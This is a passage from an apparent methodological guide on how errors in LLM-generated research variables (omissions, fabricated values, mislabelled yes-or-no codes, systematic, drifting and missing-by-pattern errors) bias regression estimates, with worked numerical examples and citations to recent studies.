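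Omissions produce errors in one direction if the dataset records "no" whenever the model finds nothing. Suppose a variable records whether a company's annual report mentions a lawsuit. A model that overlooks the mention enters 0 where the reference value is 1, so every such error is minus 1. If large companies' reports are longer and more complicated, making the mention harder to find, those companies will also have more of these errors. Requiring the model to record a gap when it finds nothing, as in the tax database, at least keeps the omission visible.

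Newer models may have a different problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, which each filled 2,002 cells from papers on brain imaging. Wrong values were more common than omissions. Accuracy was around 90 percent for simple categories, such as the type of study, and between 3 and 16 percent for variables that required judgement or information from several sections. The low figures exaggerate the problem, because scoring required an exact match and sometimes counted a correct answer in different words as wrong. But the errors in sample size were real. Gemini 3 Pro got the sample size right in 57 percent of papers and GPT 5.2 in 4 percent, since a paper typically contains several numbers that could be mistaken for it.

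The last cause is the coding rule itself. If a codebook doesn't specify which of several numbers to enter, a model may make the same choice every time, producing a consistent error if the researcher intended a different number. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, argue that the clarity of the concept and instructions often limits performance more than the model does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* traces much of the apparent error in both model and human annotation to ambiguity in the codebook.

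*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a way to tell a bad codebook rule from a bad model. The researcher keeps the model, the prompt and the settings fixed, looks for recurring errors in a set of practice texts, and traces each one to the model, doubtful human labels or a defect in the codebook. The researcher then rewrites only the defective entries and tests the new version on fresh texts. Since nothing else has changed, any improvement comes from the codebook.

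A clear rule doesn't remove every systematic bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three models label the stance of tweets about abortion, and all three chose "neutral" too often under all four prompts. The study covers one topic and only 280 tweets, but comparing the models' labels with each other would not have revealed this shared bias. In an older study of interviews with refugees and others, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), the models made the opposite error from the omissions above, applying most codes too often, especially rare ones. For many codes, their errors were also related to the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education. A conventional classifier trained on hand-coded interviews showed such a relationship for one of the 19 codes.

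*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Across four datasets and three models, the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a human label was how much people disagreed about the text. The labeller's demographic group mattered much less. This is compatible with the interview study, which looked at the people the text was about. A model can agree equally well with male and female labellers and still make more mistakes about women's interviews, and those are the mistakes to look for if gender is in the regression.

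## What does random error do to a regression estimate?

Errors unrelated to gender, party or any other variable in a regression can still distort its results. Random noise in the outcome only makes the slope less precise, but the same noise in a regressor shrinks the slope toward zero. Fabricated values and wrong yes-or-no labels affect the slope according to different formulas, because they replace the true value instead of adding noise to it.

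Nearly all of these results come from the formula for the slope in a simple regression of y on x, which is cov(x, y)/var(x). The variance, var(x), measures how spread out x is, and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how much x and y move together.

### Noise in the outcome

Suppose the language model records y + w instead of y, where w is random error. The covariance of x with y + w is cov(x, y) + cov(x, w), and the second term is zero because w is unrelated to x. So the slope is still right on average.

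But the points now scatter around the line because of w as well as e, so the standard error grows from √(var(e)/(n·var(x))) to √((var(e) + var(w))/(n·var(x))), where n is the number of rows. If w and e have equal variance, the standard error rises by 41 percent, and the researcher needs twice as many rows to restore the original precision. Bollinger and Chandra (2004), in *Iatrogenic Specification Error*, point out that the larger standard error is correct, because estimates from noisier data vary more from sample to sample. A 95 percent confidence interval still contains the true slope in 95 percent of samples.

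### Noise in a regressor

Now suppose the model records x + u instead of x. The covariance with y is still b·var(x), because u is unrelated to y. But the variance of the recorded regressor is var(x) + var(u), so the regression gives

slope = b × var(x)/(var(x) + var(u))

Random error in x flattens the estimated regression line, an effect called *attenuation*. If the true variance of x is 1 and the error variance is 0.25, the estimated slope is 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the true slope. The units with the highest recorded x rank that high partly because error raised their values. Their true x is less extreme, and so is their y, which makes the line flatter.

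Fang and colleagues simulate random error in a score of how specific students' study goals are. The true slope is 0.5, and the estimate is 0.49 with error-free scores and 0.29 with noisy ones. By the attenuation formula, the variance of the noise must be about 70 percent of the variance of the true scores. Adding one point to every error-free score leaves the estimate at 0.49.

The problem is much older than language models. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates usually come out smaller than expected. He cites a review of research on schooling and earnings in which estimates were often 25 to 33 percent too small.

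Adding rows doesn't reduce the bias, because every new row is as noisy as the old ones. If b = 0.5, x and e both have variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25, the estimates centre on 0.4 however many rows there are. As with the health bills, coverage falls as the sample grows, from 81 percent with 100 rows to 7 percent with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

If the noise is random, the data also give an upper limit for the true slope. This limit is one divided by the slope from regressing x on y, as Hausman describes. The ratio of the lower limit to the upper one equals R², the share of the variation in y that the regression explains. In the example, the lower limit is 0.4 and R² is 0.16, so the true slope lies between 0.4 and 2.5. Most researchers would find that range too wide to be useful.

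### Controls can make it worse

Most regressions include controls, which make attenuation worse because they remove some of the real variation in x but none of the random noise. As *Classical Measurement Error* (2019) explains, attenuation depends on how large the noise is compared with the variation in x that the other variables don't explain. Suppose the true values of x have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. Without controls, the estimated slope is 80 percent of the true slope. If the controls explain three quarters of the true variation in x, the remaining true variance is also 0.25, and the estimated slope is only half the true slope.

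Fixed effects, which compare each country or firm only with itself over time, are an especially strong control. Griliches and Hausman warned in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* that they can worsen the bias from measurement error. Suppose 90 percent of the true variation in a tax variable is between countries and 10 percent is within countries over time, and the noise is 5 percent as large as the total true variation. Without fixed effects, the estimated slope is about 95 percent of the true slope. With them, it is about 67 percent, because the noise is now half as large as the remaining true variation. This assumes that the language model makes a new, independent error each year. If it overstates a country's figure by the same amount every year, the fixed effect removes the error.

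Noise in one regressor also changes the coefficients on the others, and not necessarily towards zero. Let y = a + bx + cz + e, and let x rise by d on average when z rises by one unit. If noise in x leaves a share λ of its own coefficient, the coefficient on z becomes

c + (1 − λ) × b × d

Suppose that in the library example the mayor's party has no effect on spending, but each extra 10,000 dollars of household income goes with 2 dollars more library spending per resident. Towns with Democratic mayors are 20,000 dollars richer on average, so they spend 4 dollars more per resident. A researcher who controls for true income will correctly find no effect of party. If a language model reads the incomes with enough random error to shrink the income coefficient to 75 percent of its true value, controlling for income removes only 3 of the 4 dollars. The coefficient on party will then be about 1 dollar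 instead of zero, and with enough towns it will be statistically significant.

Random error can produce a false finding as well as hide a true one. *Classical Measurement Error* calls it a common but serious mistake to ignore errors in a variable because it is only a control.

### When the model replaces a value

A fabrication doesn't add noise to the true value but replaces it. Suppose a model replaces a share p of the cells in a regressor, chosen at random, with values unrelated to anything in the regression. The invented values have the same mean as the true ones and k times their variance. Only the genuine cells contribute to the covariance with y, which falls to (1 − p) × b × var(x). The variance of the column becomes (1 − p) × var(x) + p × k × var(x). Dividing one by the other gives

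slope = b × (1 − p)/((1 − p) + pk)

When the errors are in the outcome y, the covariance of x with y again falls to 1 − p times its original size, but the variance of x doesn't change because x is correct. The slope is therefore b × (1 − p), whatever the distribution of the invented values. Their spread affects only the standard error.

The table applies both formulas to library spending, with a true mean of 35 dollars and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 dollars. In this example, the model invents the values in 2 percent of the cells, roughly the share of bibliographic fields that GPT-5 invented in the test described earlier.

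| What the model enters in the invented cells | Slope kept, spending as regressor | Slope kept, spending as outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always 35 dollars (k = 0) | 100% | 98% |
| Plausible figures, standard deviation 10 (k = 1) | 98% | 98% |
| Wild figures, standard deviation 100 (k = 100) | 33% | 98% |
| Always 0 dollars | 80% | 98% |

The last row needs an extra term because its invented values have a different mean from the genuine ones. If the means differ by m, the column's variance rises by p × (1 − p) × m², which here adds 24 to the 98 from the genuine cells. A model that enters zero whenever it finds nothing can therefore distort the estimate much more than one that makes up a typical number, even though entering zero seems more honest. The first row's 100 percent holds only without controls, because with them even filling in a constant 35 dollars shrinks the slope a little.

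The fabrication rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much errors in a regressor distort its slope. Inventing two percent of the cells can leave the slope unchanged or shrink it by two thirds. The ordinary noise formula doesn't work here because it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values, whereas replacement errors are related to them. For the plausible figures, it gives 96 percent of the true slope instead of 98.

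Bollinger and Chandra derive the result for random errors in the outcome, which they call "contaminated data". They also note that the slopes on all the regressors shrink by the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change. If a model invents some of the wages in a dataset at random, a researcher will understate the effects of both education and experience on wages, but can still tell which is larger and by what factor.

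### Yes-or-no labels

Errors in a yes-or-no label can't be classical noise, because they are always related to the true value. When the true value is 1, the error can only be 0 or −1, and when it is 0, the error can only be 0 or +1. Dell and Rambachan give this as one reason to expect non-classical errors in AI-generated variables, many of which are categorical.

When the label is a regressor, the slope is the difference in average y between the units labelled yes and the units labelled no. Each group contains some units that belong in the other, which brings the two averages closer together. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to y,

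slope = b × (1 − share of yes labels that are wrong − share of no labels that are wrong)

This result goes back to Aigner (1973), *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*. The form used here is from Farahat (2026), *Who Is the Regression About?*, and makes it easier to see why rare categories are affected most.

Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 company reports mention a lawsuit, and the model misses 10 percent of these mentions and has a false positive rate of 2 percent. Of the 500 reports that mention a lawsuit, it labels 450 correctly and misses 50. Of the 9,500 that don't, it wrongly labels 190 as yes. Overall, 97.6 percent of the labels are correct, but 29.7 percent of the yes labels (190 of 640) and 0.5 percent of the no labels are wrong. The estimated slope is about 70 percent of the true slope.

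The same model does better or worse depending on how common lawsuits are:

| Reports that mention a lawsuit | Accuracy | Yes labels that are wrong | No labels that are wrong | Slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 89% |
| 20% | 96.4% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 29.7% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 31% |

Accuracy rises down the table while the slope mostly falls. When lawsuits are rare, nearly all reports are easy to label "no", which raises accuracy. But even a small error rate among so many reports produces more false positives than there are real lawsuits.

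Something similar happened in a study of remote work and pay by Battaglia and colleagues, which Gao (2026) summarises in *AI/ML Generated Regressors*. A language model labelled 16,315 job postings in San Diego, with 99 percent accuracy on test data. The researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 postings and found that the model had labelled 26 as remote, 9 of them wrongly. Correcting for false positives raised the estimated effect of remote work on log wages from 0.36 to 0.64. The 0.64 estimate depends heavily on a few postings, and another correction method gave 0.45, but both suggest that labelling errors had considerably reduced the original estimate despite the model's high accuracy.

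Random misses can also shrink an estimate if there are enough of them. Farahat studied 35,618 LinkedIn postings in which a small language model missed 55 percent of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. With the employers' labels, remote jobs paid 0.150 log points more, or about 16 percent. When Farahat chose the same number of misses at random among similar remote postings, the pay gap fell to 0.128. With the model's actual labels it fell further, to 0.086, because the model's misses weren't random.

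A label used as an outcome follows a different rule, and prevalence drops out of it. If the true share of yes's in some group is s, the labelled share is on average

false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − miss rate) × s

With the same 2 and 10 percent error rates, every difference between groups shrinks to 88 percent of its true size. In the health bill example, true shares of 12 and 8 percent would become 12.6 and 9.0 percent, so the slope would fall from 0.04 to 0.035. If a label with these error rates and 5 percent prevalence were used as a regressor instead, its estimated slope would shrink to 70 percent of its true size.

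The 88 percent applies to ordinary linear regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use logit or probit models, which fit an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes. False positives keep the share labelled yes at or above 2 percent, and misses keep it at or below 90 percent, so a curve running from 0 to 100 percent has the wrong shape. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as little as 2 percent of outcomes caused significant bias, even in large samples.

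### When averaging helps

Averaging several runs of the same model, as Fang and colleagues suggest, removes only the part of the error that changes between runs. Averaging over different cells can remove more. If a researcher combines m cells with independent errors into a group mean, the noise variance falls to var(u)/m.

Economists build newspaper indices of policy uncertainty this way. Gao describes one in which each month's value is the share of sampled articles that mention the subject. The typical error in the monthly value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of articles, and the bias in the slope is inversely proportional to the number itself.

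But averaging also removes much of the real variation, so the groups have to be large for it to help. Suppose a model scores articles for how worried they sound, and the variance of its noise equals the true variance across articles. A regression on single articles gives half the true slope. If the true monthly averages have a tenth of the variance of the articles, a regression on monthly means of 10 articles also gives half. With 100 articles a month, it gives 91 percent.

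Averaging cancels out classical errors. Mesevage's *Measurement Error* describes these as errors that are too high as often as too low and don't depend on the true value. Errors in yes-or-no labels do depend on the true value, and averaging the labels produces a different bias. If 5 percent of articles mention a subject in one month and 10 percent in another, the labels in the example above give 6.4 and 10.8 percent, however many articles there are. A true difference of 5 points looks like 4.4 points. When the monthly share is the regressor, the same change in y is divided by a smaller change in x, so the slope comes out 14 percent too large. Random fabrication also makes the slope too large, because it pulls every group mean towards the mean of the invented values. The slope on large group means becomes b/(1 − p).

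Errors can also be correlated. If a model misreads one newspaper's page layout, the data from all of that newspaper's articles may contain the same error, and averaging across the articles does not remove it.

### What trimming outliers can do

Deleting extreme values, like those in the table of invented library figures, can work very well when the errors are in a regressor. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution, the model invents 2 percent of cells, and the invented values have ten times the standard deviation of the true ones (k = 100). Dropping every row whose recorded x is more than three standard deviations of the true values from the mean raises the estimated slope from 33 percent of its true size to almost 99 percent. This removes about three quarters of the fabrications and very few genuine values. The remaining fabrications look like ordinary values, but at this error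 rate they do little harm. A cutoff can't find wrong yes-or-no labels, though, because a wrong 1 looks the same as a correct 1.

Trimming the outcome is riskier. Among units with a high x, those with the highest y are mostly the ones with a large positive e, so dropping them lowers the right end of the line. Dropping the lowest y values likewise raises the left end. If the data are normally distributed and R² is 0.3, dropping outcomes more than two standard deviations from the mean removes under 5 percent of the rows but, by Bollinger and Chandra's formula, shrinks the slope by 17 percent, even if every cell is correct. In their simulations and examples, trimming outcomes or winsorizing them (moving extreme values to the cutoff) could bias coefficients by 10 to 30 percent. They conclude that trimming can reduce bias only if the recorded outcomes exaggerate true differences, and they know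 of no study that has found such a variable.

The proof assumes normal data, so it doesn't cover a column with a few absurd values. Suppose 2 percent of outcomes are invented and are ten times as spread out as the real ones. Dropping every outcome more than three of the real outcomes' standard deviations from the mean roughly halves the standard error, and the slope is about 2 percent too small with or without the cutoff. A very wide cutoff can therefore be worthwhile, but routinely trimming the top and bottom few percent probably isn't.

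Researchers who work from documents can also use the cutoff to decide which cells to check against the source, then correct the wrong ones and keep the genuine extremes. Survey researchers usually lack this option.

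## What does systematic error do to a regression estimate?

The simplest systematic error is a constant offset, such as a 2-dollar state grant missing from every town's library spending. It usually doesn't change the slope. An offset in the outcome changes only the intercept, since cov(x, y − 2) equals cov(x, y). An offset in the regressor shifts every point sideways by the same distance, which also changes only the intercept.

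Even a constant offset can distort estimates once the researcher transforms the variable. Economists often take the logarithm of spending. If every recorded value is 2 dollars too low, the log falls by 0.07 for a town that spends 30 dollars and by 0.22 for a town that spends 10, so the error is larger for towns that spend little. An offset in x can also change the coefficient on another variable z when the regression lets the effect of x depend on z. That coefficient describes units whose recorded x is zero, and the offset changes which units those are.

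### Errors in proportion to the value

Suppose the model always enters the combined budget for libraries and museums, and that total is always 1.5 times the library budget. If spending is the outcome, the slope and its standard error are both 1.5 times too large. If spending is the regressor, both are too small by the same factor. The ratio of the slope to its standard error doesn't change, so a significant result stays significant, but the size of the effect is wrong.

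Taking logs turns a proportional error into a constant offset, since log(1.5y) = log(1.5) + log(y). Proportional errors therefore no longer bias the slope, but constant errors now can.

*AI/ML Generated Regressors* describes a study of crop burning in India that had this kind of error. A programme offered villages payments for not burning their fields, and a classifier labelled each field as burned or unburned from satellite images. The share of fields labelled unburned was 53 percentage points higher among truly unburned fields than among burned ones. This error shrank any true difference between villages to 53 percent of its size, so an effect of 0.148 appeared as 0.079. The standard error was also about half as large, at 0.041 instead of 0.084.

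This calculation assumes that the payments affected the images only by changing how many fields farmers burned. If farmers also bought equipment that made their fields look different from above, the classifier's error would depend on the payments, and multiplying by 53 percent would give the wrong answer.

### The general rule for outcomes

Ludwig and colleagues cover all these cases in a single result, their Proposition 3, which they trace back to work by Bound and colleagues in 1994. Suppose the model records y + w instead of y, where the error w can now be related to anything. The estimated slope is cov(x, y + w)/var(x), which splits into two parts:

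slope = b + cov(x, w)/var(x)

The second part is the bias, which equals the slope from regressing the errors on x. It is zero for a constant offset. For the combined library and museum budget, the error is half the true value, so the bias is half of b. For a model that replaces a random share p of the outcomes with unrelated values, the bias is −p × b, as in the previous section.

With several regressors, each coefficient shifts by the matching coefficient from a regression of the error on all of them, so adding a control can remove bias. Suppose a model understates library spending by 3 dollars in every small town, because small towns publish blurry scans, and reads the other budgets correctly. If 80 percent of towns with Republican mayors and 30 percent of towns with Democratic mayors are small, the average errors are −2.40 and −0.90 dollars. A comparison of the two groups then overstates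 spending in Democratic towns relative to Republican ones by 1.50 dollars. Controlling for whether a town is small removes this bias.

Controlling for whether a town is small removes all the bias from the coefficient on party, because party is unrelated to the error once town size is held fixed. The coefficient on town size is then wrong by the full 3 dollars. The researcher may not care about that coefficient, but the method works only if the controls include whatever made the documents hard to read.

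### The general rule for regressors

When the model's values are the regressor, it records x + u. Substituting y = a + bx + e into the slope formula gives

slope = b × cov(x + u, x)/var(x + u) + cov(u, e)/var(x + u)

The fraction multiplying b is the slope from regressing the true values on the recorded ones. With random error, it is the attenuation factor. But if the error is related to the true value, the fraction can also be greater than one, which makes the estimated effect too large. Suppose a model moves every figure halfway towards the average of 35 dollars, and so records 27.50 for a town that spends 20 and 42.50 for a town that spends 50. The recorded figures are half as spread out as the true ones, so the estimated effect doubles.

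Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, separate these influences. For small errors that are unrelated to e and to the controls, the bias depends on the variance of the error plus its covariance with the true value. Noise flattens the line by raising the variance, while guessing too close to the average steepens it by making the covariance negative. The two effects can cancel, for example if the model shrinks every deviation from the average to 80 percent of its size and adds noise whose variance is 16 percent of the true values' variance. A researcher without the reference values can't tell whether this has happened.

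The last term in the formula is zero unless the error is related to e, the part of the outcome that the true regressor doesn't explain. Such an error is called differential. It is more dangerous than the others because this term is added to the slope rather than multiplied by it, so it can create an effect where the true slope is zero.

Knowledge of later events, as in the Federal Reserve study, is one source of differential error. For example, recalled growth might rise by 0.16 points for each 1-point surprise in the next quarter's growth. If the surprises vary about as much as the recalled figures do, a regression of next quarter's growth on recalled growth has a slope about 0.16 too high, even if growth in one quarter has no relation to growth in the next.

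A more common source of systematic error is a model that fills in both the outcome and the regressor from the same document. Suppose it rates company reports for how innovative and how well managed the firm is, and confident writing raises both scores. A famous name might also raise both, since prestige cues alone shifted annotations by 12 to 13 points in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

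If the true qualities are unrelated with variance 1 each, and the errors have variance 0.25 each and a correlation of 0.8, the errors have a covariance of 0.2. Dividing that by the recorded regressor's variance of 1.25 gives a slope of 0.16. With 1,000 firms, this slope is about five standard errors from zero, so the researcher would confidently report that innovative firms are better managed. Taking one of the two variables from a different source, such as a survey of employees, would remove most of this problem.

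### Errors that average zero

Errors that average zero can still bias a slope. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies in which a language model answers questions in place of people. In its example, a researcher regresses the amount each simulated person donates on that person's political affiliation, coded 1 for one party and 0 for the other. Half the people belong to each party. On average, the model's answers are d/2 too high for people coded 1 and d/2 too low for people coded 0.

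The errors average zero over the whole sample, but their covariance with affiliation is d/4. Affiliation has a variance of 1/4, because half the values are 1 and half are 0. The slope moves by the covariance divided by the variance, which is d.

Suppose supporters of the first party would give away 40 cents of every dollar and supporters of the second party 42 cents. The true effect of belonging to the first party is −0.02. If d is 0.05, the model's figures are 42.5 cents for the first party and 39.5 cents for the second, so the estimated effect is +0.03. The overall average is still correct at 41 cents, but the estimate wrongly shows the first party's supporters as more generous.

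No group's average answer in this example is off by more than 2.5 cents. Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the largest possible error limits how far off a regression estimate can be, but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. For a difference between two groups, the limit is twice the largest error, because one group's average can be too high and the other's too low. A model accurate to within 2.5 cents is good enough for measuring a difference of 50 cents, but not a difference of 2 cents. They also show that researchers can safely use a model's values in every possible regression only if the model reproduces the reference value for every text. A researcher with one particular regression needs much less than that.

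The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic. They had three artificial labellers record whether each patient's notes mentioned a side effect, then estimated the drug's effect with a logistic regression. The true coefficient was 1.0.

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
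|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the estimate closest to the truth. About 50 percent of treated patients and 30 percent of untreated patients have the side effect. If a labeller misses a quarter of the cases among treated patients only, their measured share falls to about 37.5 percent. The measured difference between the groups then shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about 7.5, which makes the drug look much safer than it is.

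The simulation shows that a researcher can't choose between two models on accuracy alone, because a model with 94 percent accuracy could exaggerate the effect, hide most of it or leave it almost unchanged. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate this, so the simulation doesn't indicate how often models miss 25 times as many cases in one group as in another.

### False precision

As with the health bills, adding rows lowers coverage when an estimate is biased. If the bias equals one standard error, coverage is about 83 percent, which is low but perhaps tolerable. With 100 times as many rows, the same bias equals ten standard errors and coverage is practically zero.

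If the true slope is zero, every confidence interval that misses it is a false finding. A researcher with the original dataset would find a significant effect 17 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent expected without bias, and one with 100 times the data would find it practically every time. Language models worsen the problem by making it easy to add rows. To keep coverage the same with 100 times as many rows, researchers would have to cut the bias to a tenth of its size.

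Battaglia and colleagues give the general proof for regressors generated by a machine-learning model. They study the case where the model becomes more accurate as the dataset grows, so that bias and sampling error stay similar in size. The usual standard errors then give confidence intervals of the correct width, but the bias centres them in the wrong place. Making the standard errors larger doesn't correct this, although economists had mostly worried that estimated variables would make them too small.

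The remote-work data from the previous section show how far off the centre of an interval can be. The original interval ran from 0.32 to 0.41, so the corrected estimate of 0.64 is about 13 standard errors above the original estimate. The more cautious correction, 0.45, is about four standard errors above it.

Many researchers would accept labels that are 90 percent accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite, labels with that accuracy produced a bias of roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

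The choice of model and prompt can have the same effect, even when nobody knows which choice is best. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers using five versions of the prompt. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt, not human judgements. Intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but coverage fell to 78 percent with 2,000. Messing recommends averaging over several models and prompts and widening the interval to reflect their disagreement. This helps with errors that differ between models, but if all three models are biased towards long answers, the wider interval is still centred in the wrong place.

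### Changing the model partway through a panel

A *panel* follows the same units over several periods, such as 500 towns over ten years. Besides town fixed effects, researchers usually add year effects, which remove anything that happens to all towns at once. Proposition 3 still applies when the model's values are the outcome, with the fixed effects as additional regressors, so the bias is the coefficient on x from regressing the errors on x and the same fixed effects.

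Year effects absorb an error that is the same for every town, just as town effects absorb one that repeats every year. For example, if a new version of the model adds 3 dollars to every figure from 2021 onwards, the year effects absorb the extra 3 dollars.

Without year effects, that jump can bias the estimate. Suppose 40 percent of towns have Democratic mayors in the first five years and 60 percent in the last five, and the 3-dollar jump comes in between. Democratic mayors are more common in the years with inflated figures, so a simple regression on all the data overstates the difference between the parties by 60 cents.

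Fixed effects don't help when a new model changes the errors more for some units than for others. Suppose a state starts giving library grants to small towns in 2021, and the researcher compares the change in small towns with the change in large ones. The old model misses 3 dollars per resident in small towns, because of the blurry scans, and 1 dollar in large towns. In 2021 the researcher switches to a better model, which misses 1 dollar in all towns.

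| | Average error before 2021 | Average error from 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns, which receive the grant | −3 dollars | −1 dollar | +2 dollars |
| Large towns | −1 dollar | −1 dollar | 0 |

A grant with no effect would appear to raise library spending by 2 dollars per resident. Keeping the old model would have produced larger errors but the right estimate. A researcher who wants to use the better model can avoid the false effect by rerunning it on the earlier years too.

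Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result by Perkowski for experiments on simulated people. Comparing a simulated person's answers with and without the treatment cancels any bias specific to that person, but not bias that the treatment introduces. If the two biases multiply each other, even the personal bias can distort the estimated effect. In the library example, the new model makes the biggest difference in the towns whose documents were hardest to read, which are the towns that receive the grant.

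Switching to a model with the same accuracy isn't safe either, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different items. Yang and Wang compared models on a large set of exam-style questions and found that even those with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66 percent of the questions.

The model may also change without the researcher's knowledge. Ludwig and colleagues warn that companies may continuously update the training data of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. If a project codes one year of documents at a time over several months, an update partway through would affect only the years coded after it.

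Running the documents in random order greatly reduces this risk. An update halfway through would then affect about half the documents in every year, so the average error in small towns would be about −2 dollars both before and after the grant, and the change in the error would be zero on average. Random ordering takes no extra work when all the documents are available from the start, but it doesn't work for a dataset that grows every year.

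If the panel's regressor comes from the model, a switch adds jumps to x that no real event caused. Jumps unrelated to the outcome bias the estimated slope toward zero, as random noise does. If the outcome changes at the same time in the same towns, the bias can go in either direction.

### Errors that drift

Errors can also change gradually, even if the model stays the same, because the documents change. Older budgets may be poor scans, while newer ones are clean digital files. Fixed effects remove drift that is the same in every town, but not drift that is faster in some towns than in others.

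Suppose the model's error grows 20 cents a year faster in the towns that receive the grant than in the others. With five years of data before the grant and five years after, the average year in the second period is five years later than the average year in the first, so the estimated effect is 1 dollar too high. With ten years on each side, it is 2 dollars too high. In this case, a longer panel increases the bias while reducing the standard error. Using only the last year before the grant and the first year after would reduce the bias to 20 cents but leave much less data.

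Researchers can also give each town its own linear trend, which removes a steady drift. But the trends remove much of the real variation too, so they can worsen attenuation if the regressor is noisy.

Researchers can detect a steady drift because the recorded figures for the two groups move apart before the grant begins. Many already plot these earlier years to check that the groups were on similar paths. This check would miss a switch of models in the same year as the grant, because the errors don't change until the grant starts.

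### Cells that are missing by pattern

Missing values can also bias a regression estimate, even when every recorded value is correct. Regression software normally drops any row with a missing cell, and the effect on the slope depends on why the cell is missing.

Dropping rows with missing values does little harm if the gaps depend only on the regressors. Suppose an agent finds budgets for 90 percent of towns with Democratic mayors and 60 percent of towns with Republican mayors, but within each group the missing towns spend the same on average as the others. The slope is still right on average, and only the standard error grows, because fewer towns remain.

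Gaps that depend on the outcome are more serious. Suppose 100 countries pass a tax reform and 100 don't. Revenue falls by 4 percent in half of the reforming countries and doesn't change anywhere else, so the true average effect is −2 percent. If governments are reluctant to publish bad news, the agent might find no report for half of the countries that lost revenue. The reforming group would then contain 25 countries with a 4 percent loss and 50 with no loss, and the estimated effect would be −1.3 percent. Checking the recorded figures against their sources wouldn't reveal this bias, because every recorded figure is correct.

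Entering zero for missing cells can bias an estimate that would be correct if those cells were dropped. Suppose Democratic and Republican towns both spend 35 dollars on average, and cells are missing for 10 percent of Democratic towns and 5 percent of Republican ones, for reasons unrelated to spending. Dropping the towns with missing cells correctly gives no difference between the parties. Entering zero lowers the Democratic average by 3.50 dollars and the Republican average by 1.75, which creates a false difference of 1.75 dollars. Recording the gaps, as the tax database does, avoids this error.

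In a panel, the pattern of missing cells often changes as more documents go online. If only big-spending towns published budgets online in 2005, with an average of 40 dollars, and all towns did by 2025, with an average of 35, spending would appear to fall by 5 dollars even if no town had cut its budget. Town fixed effects solve this, but they don't help if a town stops publishing in the years when it cuts spending.

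### Random and systematic errors compared

The table applies to a linear regression with one regressor and many rows. For errors related to another variable, it assumes that the errors are small compared with the real variation in the data.

| Error | Variable affected | Effect on the slope | Effect on the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Outcome | None on average | Larger |
| Random noise | Regressor | Shrinks towards zero | Usually smaller, but larger if x explains most of the variation in y |
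| Constant offset | Either | None | None |
| Every value multiplied by m | Outcome | Multiplied by m | Multiplied by m |
| Every value multiplied by m | Regressor | Divided by m | Divided by m |
| Error related to the regressor | Outcome | Moves up or down by the slope of the error on the regressor | Little change |
| Error related to the unexplained part of the outcome | Regressor | Moves up or down, even if the true slope is zero | Little change |
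| Missing cells that depend only on the regressor | Either | None on average | Usually larger, because there are fewer rows |
| Missing cells that depend on the outcome | Either | Often shrinks towards zero, but can move either way | Usually larger, because there are fewer rows |

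## How far have model errors moved estimates in real studies?

In theory, systematic error can distort an estimate by almost any amount, so we need real data to learn how large the distortions usually are. One test is to change the language model or the prompt, keep the texts and the regression the same, and see how far the estimate moves.

Ludwig and colleagues did this with financial headlines from 2019. Five OpenAI models labelled each headline as positive, negative or neutral news for the company. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the others were the standard and mini versions of GPT-4o and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. The researchers gave each model nine prompts, which asked the same question but varied the reply format, told the model to act as a finance expert, or told it to think step by step. They then regressed the company's stock return over the next 1, 5 or 10 days on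 the labels, separately for each of the 45 combinations of model and prompt.

The estimates changed in size, sign and significance. For one-day returns, the coefficient on a positive label was −2.48 at the 5th percentile of the combinations and 0.08 at the 95th. For ten-day returns, it was −1.58 at the 5th percentile and 1.19 at the 95th. The average return in the sample was 0.05 over one day and 0.59 over ten.

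Most of the one-day estimates for positive labels are negative, probably because of how the regression is set up rather than because good news lowers the share price. The models also rated how big the news was, and the regression lets the effect of a label depend on that rating. The coefficient on a positive label therefore describes a positive headline with a size rating of zero, and there are probably few of those. Small differences in the ratings can then change the coefficient a lot. Different prompts did give very different estimates in this regression, but the estimates would probably have varied less in a regression on the labels alone.

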